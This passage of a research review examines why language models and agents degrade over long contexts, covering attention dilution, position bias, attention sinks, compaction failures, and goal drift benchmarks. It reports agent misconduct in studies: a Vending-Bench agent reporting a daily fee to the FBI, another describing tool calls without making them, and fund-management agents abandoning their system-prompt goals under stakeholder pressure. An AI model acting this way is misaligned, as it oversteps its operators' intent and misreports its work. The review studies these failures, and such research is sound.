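Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, proves a similar $1/n$ result and uses it to explain a wide set of test scores. The models had to choose which of five replies best suited a user whose preferences were somewhere in the context. As the context grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 fell from 66.4 to 49.0 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4 to 58.1. Dilution could explain these declines, but so could other causes. The theorem describes one attention layer whose score distributions don't change with length. It implies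 that the attention weight on relevant material falls roughly 128-fold over that range, while the test scores fell by only about a quarter. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 57.0 to 63.6 per cent between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, although the longer tests had only 156 cases each.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, because they measured the dilution and then counteracted it. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a collection of documents and give the code number of the one that answered a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of the output hardly changed. Individual attention heads still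 ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the information was partly there but diluted by the other documents.

Position can't explain this decline, because Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position count at every document, so by that count all the documents were equally far from the query.

Their remedy was to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, and to let some layers attend to only a few documents. The first step follows from the formula above. If every score is multiplied by $s \ln n$, the relevant token's weight becomes

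$$\frac{n^{sd}}{n^{sd} + n - 1},$$

which stays at about one half or more whenever $sd$ is at least 1. With both changes, the share of queries answered correctly at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2 to 20.0 per cent on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions.

That does not explain most of the decline, since accuracy had been 95.8 per cent with 500 documents. A conventional search model compares the query with one vector per document, so it has no softmax over the collection, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent in the same test. Most of the loss therefore came from having more plausible wrong answers to choose from. Dilution accounts for the remaining drop from about 20 per cent to almost nothing, in a very small model working far beyond its training length.

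### Interference from similar items

A token that closely resembles the relevant one takes far more weight than ordinary filler. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, show that if $m$ competing tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the relevant token, its weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}.$$

In the record of a repeated game, the right line competes for an attention head's weight with the matching words in all the other rounds. Suppose it scores 5 points higher than each of them. It can then get at most 75 per cent of the weight in a record of 50 rounds and 23 per cent in one of 500, even if the rest of the text gets none. The longer record is only about 15,000 tokens, so similar text can dilute attention at a much shorter length than plain filler does.

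Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on logs of 25 to 500 bank transactions. Each line gave the balances before and after a transaction, and each log contained one error. Accuracy fell sharply as the logs grew, even though the error stayed the same. Reasoning before answering helped with short logs but made little difference with long ones. They explain that the model uses the same attention to write its reasoning, so the reasoning can't recover a line unless a token in it gives that line substantial attention weight.

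That condition means that reasoning can help. When a model goes through a record in order, it writes "Round 37", and this phrase may match one line far better than the original question did. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better with reasoning in Jain and Velingker's word-order test, so larger models seem to benefit in some way like this.

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to train the model briefly on the context before it answers. They change only the matrices that produce the queries, so the context's keys and values stay fixed while the relevant line's attention score can rise further above the others. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two standard long-text tests. The gains fit their account, although extra training on the text might also help in other ways.

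Other researchers have varied the amount of similar material and measured only the answers. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) put text between a list of ten facts and a question about them. Repeating the nursery rhyme *Humpty Dumpty* lowered recall slowly, while related information lowered it much more. *Unable to Forget* (2025) asked models for the latest of several values given for the same item. The errors clustered around the right answer when there were few earlier values, but spread out as the number grew, and eventually the models gave answers that weren't in the text.

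*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in all of them, earlier values interfered with recall of later values more than the reverse. So when an agent's partner changes strategy, the old moves are likely to interfere with the agent's recall of the new ones. Over 97 per cent of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. Models invented answers in under 1 per cent of cases, which conflicts with the last stage in *Unable to Forget*.

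These tests show that similar material does harm, but they don't show that the softmax causes it. The weight formula does not depend on the competitors' positions. In Jain and Velingker's test, however, near misses harmed Opus only when they were scattered through the text, not when they were next to the target, so how a model searches must also matter.

### The causal mask and the pull of early tokens

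Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This gives early tokens an advantage that builds up from layer to layer. Suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third from each token. The second layer averages the three vectors again, but half of the second token's vector now comes from the first token. As a result, the third token's vector is 61 per cent from the first token, 28 per cent from the second and 11 per cent from itself.

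*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that with attention alone, and enough layers, all influence ends up with the first token. This doesn't happen in real models because they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so recent tokens keep more of their influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added these connections to the theory, which then often predicts a U-shaped profile, with more influence at both ends of the context than in the middle. With them, the average distance between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

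This pattern can appear without training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. It was nearly the same with and without position encoding, and it was still there in the trained version. Chowdhury measured how strongly each input token affects the final vector, but does not claim that this equals the chance of retrieving a fact.

The text that most influences a model's output is not always the text it retrieves most accurately. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find one of eight items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias. They were worst in the middle only after training on data in which the answer always came first or last. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in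 LLMs* (2025) likewise produced the U-shape by training models on a mixture of long-term and short-term recall. The mask creates a bias that training can strengthen or offset, which would explain why Chroma found no position effect in its needle test.

### Attention sinks

The first tokens also attract attention weight for a reason unrelated to their content. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that models put the surplus weight on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to, and named these tokens attention sinks.

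Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by deleting the sinks. They ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens available. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered. Attention weight on the opening tokens therefore doesn't mean that a model is using an instruction written there. Keeping the sinks also doesn't restore any of the deleted text.

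Softmax seems to make sinks necessary. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced it with a function whose weights needn't add up to 1, and no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, so a head could contribute almost nothing. This removed the sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a gate removes sinks only if it responds to the token's current state. Gates that depended only on position or on the original token left the sinks in place. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also treats sinks as a way for a head to contribute nothing, so a head with a gate doesn't need them.

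*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises the gate's effects in the 15-billion-parameter model. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. After the developers extended the context beyond the training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on *RULER* at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated model scored 31.7.

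The missing sink probably doesn't account for that whole gain. Freeing this much weight raises the share left for all other tokens by a factor of 1.8, whereas a context ten times longer can cut a token's weight by a factor of ten. The gate also changes what each head passes on. Gollapudi and colleagues added a sink to their document model to absorb unwanted weight and found that it barely helped. In models without a gate, sinks may even be useful, since the 2025 study of recall demands found that they supported long-term recall in its models.

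### Position encoding and distances rare in training

Attention scores by themselves don't depend on word order, so most models add it through rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE treats the query and the key as sets of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a single pair, the score between tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\big(\phi + (i-j)\theta\big),$$

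where $\phi$ is the angle between query and key before rotation and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. The score thus depends on the distance between the tokens. Each pair has its own rotation speed. Wu and colleagues show that the slowest pairs favour nearby tokens, though gently, because they turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. At that speed, a pair needs some 31,000 tokens to turn half a circle, after which the cosine starts to rise again. In their small networks, RoPE weakened the pull of early tokens but didn't remove it.

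A model also has to learn what large rotations mean, but training gives it few examples. A text of 128,000 tokens contains 127,000 pairs of tokens that are 1,000 apart, but only 1,000 pairs that are 127,000 apart. Most training texts are far shorter and contain no pairs that far apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) attributes the gap between claimed and usable context to this imbalance. For Llama 3.1 70B, it estimates a usable context of 64,000 tokens. It proposes shifting the position numbers when the model runs, so that distant tokens get distances that were common in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that rare positions contribute almost nothing to weight updates, but it draws on the same earlier analysis, so it is not independent support.

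Two interventions show that position matters in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* describes a change to RoPE that improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores on NoLiMa. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even with masked filler, which takes no attention weight and so can't dilute attention to the rest of the context. Neither result shows that position matters because some distances are rare in training.

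Scarce examples of long dependencies are a related but separate problem. A model learns little about distant recall from even a very long text if it can predict each word from the previous paragraph. *FocuSFT* (2026) argues that dilution makes this worse, because a model whose attention is spread thinly during training attends only weakly to the relevant text and so never learns to focus on it. Its remedy sharpens attention on relevant content during fine-tuning. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* made Mistral 7B less sensitive to position by training it further on examples whose answers could be anywhere in the text. Those examples supplied both rare distances and tasks that required information from far back, so the result can't show which of the two the earlier training lacked.

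### Designs that rely less on softmax attention

Some recent models use full attention in only a minority of their layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as using it in a quarter of its layers, with the gate that removes sinks. The other layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running state of 128 by 128 numbers however long the context is. At each token, the layer updates the state using the difference between the new value and what the state already predicts, and lets some of the old content fade.

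Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keep a state of fixed size. They also report that the model has no position encoding, because the fading of older material in that state already conveys order. Its context window is a million tokens. The 69 layers don't use softmax, so softmax dilution can't occur in them, and the model has no unfamiliar rotations because it doesn't use RoPE. But a state of fixed size can't keep every detail of a growing record, so precise recall of an old line probably depends on the 24 remaining layers, which use attention.

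It is still unclear whether such designs read a long context more evenly. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores at a million tokens, but no measurements of attention. In their own four models, each with about a million parameters, the size of the sink and the bias towards certain positions changed independently, and the gate didn't reproduce its published effect. Results from models this small can't predict how Kimi K3 behaves, but they are a reason to measure recall by position even in a model without sinks.

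## How the decline shows in agents' runs

Most of the tests described so far used essays, word lists or search results, not an agent's own record. It is harder to measure whether a model uses that record less well as it grows, because longer runs also give the agent more chances to make a mistake and often come from harder tasks. Compaction may also have removed part of the record before the agent goes wrong.

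### Questions about the log of a run

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by having a simple program produce the runs. The program plays a guessing game in which the hidden answer is a Pokémon with a type, abilities and numerical statistics. In each round it looks up Pokémon with certain attributes, guesses one, and gets feedback on how each attribute of its guess compares with the hidden Pokémon's. Language models then answer questions about the logs, which range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The logs look like an agent's record, but the models answering the questions didn't produce them.

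Accuracy fell as the logs grew, but the length at which it fell varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 still scored above 50 per cent at 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, and at 1 million GPT-4.1 scored below 30 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40 per cent. The open-weight models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen models, started lower and were close to zero at 1 million.

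Fang and colleagues also varied the form of the log while keeping its total length about the same. In the concise form, the lookup tool returns only the creatures that match every attribute, so a log contains hundreds of short rounds. In the verbose form, it returns a complete list for each attribute, so there are fewer rounds with long blocks of tool output. For each type of question, they calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to collect the evidence. GPT-4.1 scored as follows on logs of 128,000 tokens:

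| Form of log | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2 |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3 |

The same model at the same total length could thus be right two-thirds of the time or a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell as the amount of text to go through rose, but four averages can't establish a general rule, and questions about tool output may be harder for other reasons. The two rows about feedback avoid that second problem because their questions don't depend on tool output. On these questions, GPT-4.1 scored about 21 points higher when the log had a few rounds full of irrelevant text than when it had hundreds of short rounds.

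Some of the models' success came from knowing about Pokémon. One task requires a model to combine all the feedback in the log and name the hidden creature. GPT-4.1 managed this in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the shorter logs. When codes such as "Item_84" replaced the names and attributes, nearly every model's score dropped to almost zero. An agent in an invented simulation has no such knowledge, so it may keep track of events less well than its scores on familiar material suggest.

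### Searches that end too early

Agents do read their own records in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They had up to 100 turns to answer hard questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. They ran on four open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5, with context windows of about 200,000 tokens, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with a window of 256,000.

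Many runs ended in what Xia and colleagues call an inconclusive search failure, in which the agent either gave up or gave a wrong answer while noting in its reasoning that the answer was unconfirmed. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this happened in 58.2 per cent of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4 per cent of Qwen3.5's. Neither model reached the turn limit or filled its context window in any run on that test. GLM-4.7 averaged only 28 tool calls per run, and Qwen3.5 only 22.

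Inconclusive failures became much more common as runs grew longer, while accuracy fell. The agents stopped too early even on questions they could answer. Among questions that a model got right in at least four of five attempts, a substantial share of the failed attempts were inconclusive. The difficulty of the questions may therefore not fully explain the pattern, although hard questions do produce both long runs and failures.

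To separate the effect of length from that of content, Xia and colleagues had a model label each step of GLM-4.7's runs by whether the agent was struggling (repeatedly failing or making no progress). Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps generally ended inconclusively more often. Among runs with a similar share, longer ones ended inconclusively more often. The second result doesn't isolate length, because if half the steps in each of two runs are failures, the longer run contains more failures in total. The agent therefore has more discouraging text to read, as well as more text overall.

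Telling the agents to keep searching hardly helped. Up to two such prompts per run lowered GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failure only from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent. Shortening the context had a far larger effect. In these BrowseComp results for Qwen3.5, the agent replaced its record with a summary whenever it reached a set length:

| Length at which the agent summarises | Correct (per cent) | Inconclusive failure (per cent) | No answer before the limit (per cent) | Average tool calls |
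|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

The model and the questions are the same in every row, so the differences between rows are good evidence that the accumulated record made the agent stop early. Summarising at 32,000 tokens removed nearly all the inconclusive failures, but most of those searches ran out of turns instead, and accuracy was about the same at all three thresholds.

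A summary removes text and failed attempts together, so the table can't show which of the two mattered. When another method deleted old search results but kept the agent's earlier reasoning, Qwen3.5's rate of inconclusive failure was 33.8 per cent, so the agent's own account of its failed searches may have been part of the problem. Xia and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their developers usually hide the reasoning, so it isn't known whether those models also give up early.

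### Why longer tasks fail more often anyway

An agent can succeed less often on longer tasks without getting any worse during a run. Suppose a task has 20 required stages, and the agent completes each one 97 per cent of the time when it starts that stage fresh. If it does equally well in the full task, it will finish all 20 stages only $0.97^{20}$, or 54 per cent, of the time. The drop from 97 to 54 per cent comes from ordinary errors adding up over more stages, though it could be mistaken for long-context degradation.

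Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose subtracting this effect. Researchers first run the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point, where the earlier stages are already complete. They multiply the success rates to predict success on the full task:

$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$. They then run the whole task from start to finish and calculate the horizon residual,

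$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

If the agent in the example actually finishes 35 per cent of the time, the residual is $\ln(0.54/0.35)$, or about 0.44. A residual of zero would mean the agent does as well as its results on the short stages predict. A negative residual would mean it does better than predicted, perhaps because it notices and repairs its mistakes during a full run.

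Quite a small change at each stage can produce a residual of 0.44. An agent that completed every stage 94.9 per cent of the time, instead of 97, would finish the full task 35 per cent of the time. Detecting such a change takes many runs. With $m_i$ trials of stage $i$ and $m_0$ full runs, the approximate variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Gamma_H) \approx \sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1-P_{\text{observed}}}{m_0 P_{\text{observed}}},$$

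if all trials are independent. With 100 trials of each stage and 100 full runs, the standard error in the example is 0.16, so the residual is clearly above zero. With only 20 full runs it is 0.31, and the agent's shortfall could be due to chance.

Even a well-measured residual can have several causes. The model may have used a long record badly, but it may also have lost its plan, failed to recover from a mistake, or made errors that led to more errors. In programming, the agent's own faulty edits can make later work harder regardless of what is in its context. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each began from correct code, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. This drop suggests that the state of the code is one cause, and shortening the prompt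 would not fix the code.

The result also depends on how researchers divide the task. An agent given a prepared starting point may be able to see from it what to do next, which it would have to work out in a full run. That raises the predicted success rate and therefore the residual. Two reasonable ways of choosing the stages could give residuals with opposite signs. Breaking the residual down by stage shows where performance first falls short of the prediction, but the cause may have occurred much earlier.

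To test whether the long history causes the decline, researchers could repeat the task, shortening the history periodically but keeping the files, available information and budget the same. They would also need a new prediction for that version. Peng and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and none of the studies they reviewed carries out the whole procedure.

### The shape of the decline

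If an agent completes every step with the same probability $r$, its chance of completing $H$ steps is $r^H$, which falls geometrically as $H$ grows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that this geometric curve fitted agents' success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The nine models, none of them close to the current frontier, ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

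Three of the four tasks involve following a sequence of instructions, such as updating account balances. In the fourth, the agent has to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to discover the next one. These are some of the success rates on that task, in per cent:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
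| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |

The larger models' success rates fell faster than a constant success rate per step would predict. If 16 steps were no harder than two separate runs of 8 steps, Qwen2.5-72B would succeed 76 per cent of the time ($0.87^2$), but it succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B would succeed 45 per cent of the time, but it never succeeded at 16 steps. The table doesn't show why the longer runs were harder for these two models. Single entries also deserve little weight, because all the scores are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per entry, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4.

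Across all the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last third. This may simply be because old mistakes remain in the answer, not because the agents are getting worse. For example, an agent that gets an account balance wrong will keep reporting wrong balances even if it handles every later instruction perfectly.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context doesn't. The argument rests on three versions of the instruction tasks:

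- In the natural version, the agent receives one instruction per turn and keeps its full history.
- In the compressed version, it receives the same instructions over the same number of turns, but sees only a short recent history and a carried-over state.
- In the padded version, it receives all the instructions in a single prompt.

Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.69 in the compressed version and 0.40 in the padded version. The compressed version declined fastest, though one might expect it to decline more slowly if length were the problem. But compression also removed information that the agent may have needed, and this loss could have hidden any benefit from the shorter context. The runs also had at most 32 short steps, so they are a poor test of what happens when an agent's record reaches tens of thousands of tokens.

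The forecasts for longer tasks are even less reliable. Mittal predicts 42 per cent success on 8-step tasks from an average success rate of 61 per cent per step, but $0.61^8$ is only about 2 per cent. Averaging separate curves for each model and task could give a higher figure, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

### When compaction removes what the agent needs

Qwen3.5's search agent benefited from losing its old record because this removed most of its failed searches. Other tasks depend on old details. In the Pokémon logs, for example, every piece of feedback narrows down the answer. Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B several memory systems that store extracts or summaries of the log and retrieve them when needed, but at most lengths the model did better with the full log. The memory systems often failed to retrieve every clue, and one missing clue can make the answer wrong.

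When compaction fails, agents can repeat work they have already finished. This happened in one training campaign for T1, a 122-billion-parameter model from Tencent that works in a Linux terminal (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *T1*). The requested length of the summaries didn't fit the space available for the context, so 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the software kept only a short fragment of the history instead. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

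The extra turns alone would be weak evidence of forgetting, because Yang and colleagues report no matching run with working summaries, and training can lengthen runs for good reasons. In T1's main training run, the average number of turns increased from 10.4 to about 20.7, while its score on a held-out test rose well above its starting level. The repeated work is much stronger evidence, because an agent that could see its completed steps would have little reason to do them again. Someone who looked only at the agents' behaviour might blame a long context, but the agents' context was missing most of the run.

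Compaction also doesn't necessarily cause the failures that follow it. Peng and colleagues cite results from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. None of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9 per cent of those that didn't. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But an agent that is stuck keeps adding to its context until compaction begins, while one that succeeds quickly may never reach that point. Compaction may have caused some of the failures, or it may mostly have occurred in runs that were already failing.

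### Breakdowns in a simulated business

The agents in Vending-Bench run a vending machine for months of simulated time. They start with $500, pay a $2 daily fee, order stock by email and have it put in the machine. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times for up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

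The breakdowns often started with a small misunderstanding. An agent would read the expected delivery date, try to stock the machine that morning, and get an error because the goods didn't arrive until later in the day. Waiting would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided in one run that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences without making them, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

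Backlund and Petersson tested whether such failures came from a growing context by comparing two dates, the day when sales stopped and the day when the agent's memory became full:

| Model | Sales stopped (average day) | Memory full (average day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
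| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the dates is only 0.17, and they conclude that the growing input can't be the only reason for the decline. That conclusion is sound, but the comparison can't show how the agents would have performed with a much longer context. "Full" here refers to the benchmark's own limit of 30,000 tokens, while the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million.

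Context length may still have contributed to a breakdown that came after the memory filled, because the context stayed at its maximum length from then on. If reading 30,000 tokens gave an agent a small extra chance of misunderstanding something each day, the serious mistake could come weeks later. The program also began dropping the oldest text at that point, so the agents that failed afterwards may have lost information they needed.

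The correlation is fragile because it rests on nine averages. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. That model stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111, possibly because an agent that has stopped selling writes less each day. Even the higher figure isn't good evidence that full memory causes breakdowns, because both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per simulated day. A better test would compare the two dates within individual runs.

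In one experiment, Backlund and Petersson varied the amount of history directly by giving GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. It performed worse with the larger memories. This agrees with other tests in which long contexts harmed performance, but results varied widely between runs, and a larger memory also keeps old misunderstandings in the context for longer, which could also explain the result. Performance declined over time even with the 10,000-token memory.

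The agents had tools for saving notes outside the context, which could have preserved important facts after they dropped out of it. GPT-4o mini used these tools about equally often whatever the size of its memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back, so it couldn't use them to recover lost facts.

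## How agents lose hold of early goals and promises

A commitment is a goal, rule, plan or promise fixed earlier in a run that should bind the agent's later actions. It can't influence those actions if the agent never looks back at it, as with a plan in a note that the agent doesn't reread. To act on a commitment late in a run, the model has to find it in the context, recognise that it applies to the current situation, and give it more weight than recent text that favours something else.

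### What each kind of commitment requires

An instruction in the system prompt is usually the easiest commitment for an agent to find because it is at the top of every prompt, although position effects can make it harder to use there. Recognising when the instruction applies is harder if it has a condition. For example, an agent told to change strategy once a fund reaches a certain size has to notice when that happens. Later text, such as dozens of messages from people who want something different, may also override the instruction.

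An agent may record its plan in its reasoning, in a message or in a file of notes. The plan has no effect if the program running the agent deletes the reasoning that contains it, or if the agent doesn't open the notes. If the agent has revised its plan several times, it also has to work out which version is current. Even when it finds the current version, it may give more weight to recent events. Sometimes it has good reason to, so an abandoned plan isn't necessarily a failure.

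A promise to another agent often takes up one line among many similar offers and replies, so an agent can easily miss it or confuse it with another. It can also be hard for the agent to recognise when a promise applies. A promise to help a partner if a third player attacks may not matter for fifty rounds, and the report of the attack won't mention it. An agent that does connect the attack to its promise may still find that it gains more by breaking the promise.

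### Early evidence from chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how long a chatbot keeps following its system prompt. They gave each of two copies of a model its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French," and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question and scored the answer automatically. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

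In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, though it had seen only that instruction's effects on the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instruction within eight rounds.

To look for a cause of the drift, Li and colleagues measured the share of attention weight that one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between turns. If the head had spread its weight evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly, whoever was writing. The partner's messages therefore seem to matter more than the number of tokens alone. But Li and colleagues note that they observed only a correlation between fading attention and drift.

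They then changed the attention directly with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. This made Llama 2 follow its instructions more reliably but lowered its MMLU score. Split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt in early rounds of the conversation, but worse in later ones. So extra attention to an instruction can help a model follow it, but this doesn't prove that the natural fall in attention caused the drift.

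### Goal drift in a simulated fund

The chatbots only had to keep up a style or remember a fact. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal that other people in the simulation wanted them to abandon. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Each quarter, which is one step in the simulation, it receives market news and a list of stocks, and it can look up companies' emissions, buy and sell. Its system prompt sets the goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. High-emission stocks grow much faster than low-emission ones, so the agent can't pursue both.

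Arike and colleagues measure goal drift as a departure from a baseline run that has the same goal but no pressure to abandon it. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline, and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test, the score for drift through actions is

$$D = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test scores $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. The maximum score is 1. The score covers the whole test period, so an agent that abandons its goal halfway scores lower than one that abandons it at the start. Negative differences count as zero, so an agent that only varies around its baseline still averages slightly above zero.

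In one set of 30-step tests, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news articles about the success of funds with the opposite strategy. A pension fund might complain that green investments were costing retirees money. The messages never directly ordered the agent to change its goal.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other, greatly reduced drift in every case.

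These results are poor evidence of forgetting. An agent may abandon its goal under pressure without having forgotten it, and Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The scores under the weak prompt may also overstate the effect of the pressure. All the baseline runs used the strong prompt, so part of the difference could come from the wording of the goal.

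In the goal-switching tests, the agent has to remember more. Its final goal is to minimise emissions, but its system prompt instructs it to maximise profit first, until the fund reaches $5 billion. It must then switch goals at once and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody tells it when the fund has reached the target, so an agent that remembers both goals will still fail if it doesn't check.

Arike and colleagues varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps and scored the next 10 steps. They added a score for drift through inaction, which measures how much larger the share of high-emission stocks is in the final portfolio than in the baseline. All the goal-switching tests used strong prompts.

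Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version, which combined goal switching with pressure. Across 240 goal-switching runs, with and without pressure, it always scored zero for drift through actions and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, even without pressure. Drift generally increased with the length of the profit phase, and it was greater through inaction than through actions. Agents often bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they already had.

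At the end of the runs that combined switching with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its system prompt, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs. GPT-4o mini had therefore either lost track of its final goal or stopped treating it as the one to follow, so its errors were not just slow or clumsy trading.

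### Distance from the goal, or imitation of the past

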